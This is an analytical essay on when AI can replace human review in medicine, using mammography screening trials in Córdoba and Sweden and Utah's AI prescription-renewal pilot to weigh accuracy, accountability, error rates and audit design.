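The AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, or roughly 220 women, about 190 of whom didn't have cancer. The trial's plan allowed a relative rise of no more than 5%, so the strategy failed its test on recall. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a news report by Allegretto, wrongly says that the strategy passed this test. The strategy also found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers, so some of the extra detection may be overdiagnosis.

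All 54 of the cancers that only the AI strategy found were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support, so the higher detection rate didn't come from leaving examinations unread. Another 24 cancers were found only in standard reading, and 11 of these were in the unread group. A program could get much the same gain by reading everything with AI support, an option the trial didn't test. The decision to stop reading low-risk examinations therefore has to depend on the work it saves and the cancers it misses.

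In the standard strategy, radiologists made 39,834 readings of the 19,917 low-risk examinations and found those 11 cancers, or one for every 3,600 readings. Radiologists in the AI strategy found one for every 100 readings. Even the eleventh cancer in Aberdeen, which took 449 reviews to find, required far less work than a cancer in Córdoba's low-risk group.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, cites a comparison of 11 cancers missed with AI and 54 missed without it. A fair comparison would use all 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, which is still fewer than half of 54. The company also reports that 91% of the missed cancers, which fits ten of the 11, were each noticed by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably subtle. The company states in its disclaimer that neither the software's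 American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader.

### What the trial could and couldn't detect

The trial's main strength is its parallel reading. If the AI cleared a woman but a radiologist saw her cancer, the program still recalled her, and the researchers could count the AI's miss. These cancers matter most when deciding whether to drop human reading, because radiologists would have found them.

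The trial couldn't detect cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some will appear later as interval cancers, but counting them can't show which strategy is safer. Every woman had both kinds of reading, and doctors treated any cancer that either found, so nobody can observe what would have happened with the AI strategy alone. Follow-up of the 19,917 women could still show the total number of cancers in the low-risk group.

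An American study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025) did use later diagnoses, from a state cancer registry. A commercial AI labelled about 58% of the digital mammography examinations low-risk, and these included 6% of the cancers diagnosed within a year. In Córdoba, the unread group contained 11 of the 252 known cancers, or about 4%. Both figures suggest that cancer is much less likely, but still possible, in examinations that current software labels low-risk.

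A 63.6% cut in readings would also free a much smaller share of radiologists' total working time. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, screen reading took about 9% of the working days available to Norway's breast radiologists in 2024. Cutting it by 63.6% would free about 6% of their time, or roughly four full-time posts across the country.

### Keeping one reader

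The Swedish MASAI trial tested a smaller reduction. Its AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person read every mammogram. This still reduced screen readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Screening caught 81% of the cancers known after two years in the AI group and 74% in the group with ordinary double reading. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

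The trial compared separate groups of women, so it could count the interval cancers that each strategy left behind.

| Interval cancers within two years | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Large | 38 | 48 |
| Aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

The AI group did better in every row, but each difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, and it did. The evidence comes from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

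MASAI is good evidence for removing the second reader from low-risk examinations, but it didn't test removing the first. Gommers said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The Córdoba figures give a rough idea of what the first reader adds. If either radiologist was equally likely to be the one who noticed a subtle cancer, a single reader would have found about six of the 11 cancers in the low-risk group. That would have taken 19,917 readings, or about 3,300 for each cancer found. Some programs may think this is worth the work, while others may prefer to spend the time on biopsies or ultrasound, especially where women are already waiting for them.

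Results also looked favorable when Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving mammograms tagged as normal unread. A randomized trial that left all such mammograms unread and measured interval cancers as an outcome would be much better evidence.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how far it can withdraw human review from a treatment decision. A state program lets officials temporarily waive rules for companies trying out AI. Under the program, Doctronic launched a chatbot in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

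The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the AI send renewal authorizations directly to a pharmacist. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals and relaxed some telehealth requirements. It also agreed not to discipline doctors who act only as the named prescriber, rely on the AI and never deal with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

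A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the medicine is working. It sends the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

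The contract reduces the routine review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of the refill program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the program only after the launch, and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment or develop unnoticed side effects.

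The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI makes the assessment the board wanted, and that physicians were still approving every renewal. Physician approval was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the third phase.

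Doctronic replies that ordinary care falls short of the board's description. Its proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company was preventing gaps in care, not replacing the patient's own doctor. If the alternative is a rushed signature or no medicine at all, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could easily be safer. Settling this would require measuring how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and the published results don't include that comparison.

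### What the early data show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

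The 97% figure favors the AI because a renewal needed approval from only one of two physicians. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, the second approved about six of those, and both had doubts about the other three. The second physician reviewed only disagreements, so the process also couldn't detect renewals that the AI and the first physician both got wrong. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

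Physicians said the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the existing agreement figures wouldn't apply to the newly approved cases, which would need their own review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. It also says that outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system, and that the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is only partly reassuring, because even if none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 such patients, it could still be as high as about 0.25%.

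The program was still in its first phase in August. Pavelle's company described a second phase with checks on 10% of cases, but the contract calls for complete review. The state should clarify which applies. The contract ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension, but no decision on that seems to have been published.

Meanwhile, the experiment has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that four companies had pilots and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) says that the newer pilots include first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of treatment, so good results on renewals would only weakly support extending the pilots to first prescriptions. Law professor Michelle Mello had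 warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, although she considered most of Doctronic's drugs low risk.

### The accountability argument

Some doctors would keep a clinician involved even if the AI were more accurate. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue this in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarized in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, which often has no single correct answer.

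A blood thinner lowers the risk of stroke and raises the risk of bleeding. A patient who has watched a parent live with a severe stroke may accept more bleeding risk than a patient who falls every week. Trials and guidelines provide estimates of both risks, but not of how much each matters to the patient. Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician should make this decision with the patient and answer for the result. They add that this ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome".

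Much existing review doesn't meet that condition. A doctor whose name appears on a Utah renewal but who never saw the case wouldn't meet it, and neither would a physician who approves a hundred AI recommendations an hour. Adding a signature may make it easier to assign blame even when no one has thought about the decision for that patient.

The argument has two weaker points. First, clinicians who will answer for the result may weigh options differently from a system with nothing to lose, as Parsons and Rodman say, but that doesn't mean they choose better. Higher stakes didn't help the junior clinicians in the study Ashoo describes, although the consultations were simulated and nobody had a real stake in them. Second, a person or company can answer for harm without reviewing each case. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could compensate an injured patient but wouldn't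 replace talking through a difficult choice with them. Mello points out that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable.

### Two reasons for review

Hospitals often use one review for both accuracy and accountability, which makes it hard to tell whether it works. Review for accuracy should produce better decisions than the AI alone. If reviewers' overrides cause more harm than they prevent, the hospital should stop them or limit them to cases where reviewers do better than the AI. Review for accountability needs a different test, because the share of AI errors caught doesn't show whether a clinician understood the patient's circumstances, discussed the choice and could explain it afterwards.

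A hospital could accept an accurate AI's diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat without a routine second reading, and still require a doctor to discuss blood thinners with the patient. The doctor should be able to question the diagnosis if the patient mentions information the AI didn't have.

Reading a low-risk mammogram is mostly review for accuracy, since the woman either has a visible cancer or doesn't. Choosthe threshold involves values, but a screening program can make that choice once, in public, rather than 20,000 times. Prescription renewals are harder to classify. Renewing a vitamin D supplement is close to checking a rule. Renewing an antidepressant after three years may raise the question of whether the patient still wants it, and the AI's questions about effectiveness and side effects might not reveal that. This concern is probably the best version of the medical board's objection,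 and it applies to some of the drugs on the list much more than others.

### Conditions to check first

A hospital should check the AI's error rate among the cases it would leave unreviewed, separately for each important group. In Córdoba, nine of the 11 cancers in the unread group were in tomosynthesis examinations, which produce three-dimensional images. The rate was about one cancer in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and one in 5,400 unread digital mammograms. A program that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the combined rate, though the difference may just reflect radiologists seeing more cancers on tomosynthesis. Eleven cancers are too few to compare women by age or breast density.

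Error rates also depend on how common the disease is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites rates of abnormal chest X-rays from 1% to 20%. Suppose an AI misses 5% of abnormal X-rays and clears 60% of normal ones. About one in 1,200 cleared patients has a missed abnormality if 1% of X-rays are abnormal, and one in 49 if 20% are. The same software might therefore be safe to use without case-by-case review in a screening van but not in a chest clinic.

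The harm from each error matters as much as the number of errors. Doctronic's original list included vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. In a single agreement rate, a mistake with any of them counts the same. The state could end routine review for supplements and keep it for drugs that can quickly cause serious harm. It has already removed one drug from the list, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

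Reversibility depends on whether someone will notice the error in time. A pharmacist can stop a renewal, and a 30-day renewal limits the damage better than a 90-day one. But the patient's usual doctor gets no alert about the renewal, so an error could continue until the patient mentions it or the doctor checks the medication history. If the AI misses a cancer on a mammogram, the cancer may go unnoticed until the woman's next mammogram two years later, unless she develops symptoms first.

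Finally, an audit must be able to find the errors that reviewers used to catch. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, five of them seriously wrong. A 5% random sample would include at least one of the five in only about 22% of months. Sampling blood thinners more heavily than vitamins would help. Random rereading is even weaker in screening, where a 5% sample of Córdoba's unread examinations would contain, on average, about 0.5 cancers that radiologists could see. A screening program would instead have to link its unread examinations to a cancer registry and re-examine the mammograms of women who later developed cancer.

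The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it resume case-by-case review, and who would do the reviewing. A program that has cut its reading staff by half can't return to double reading the week after a software update goes wrong.
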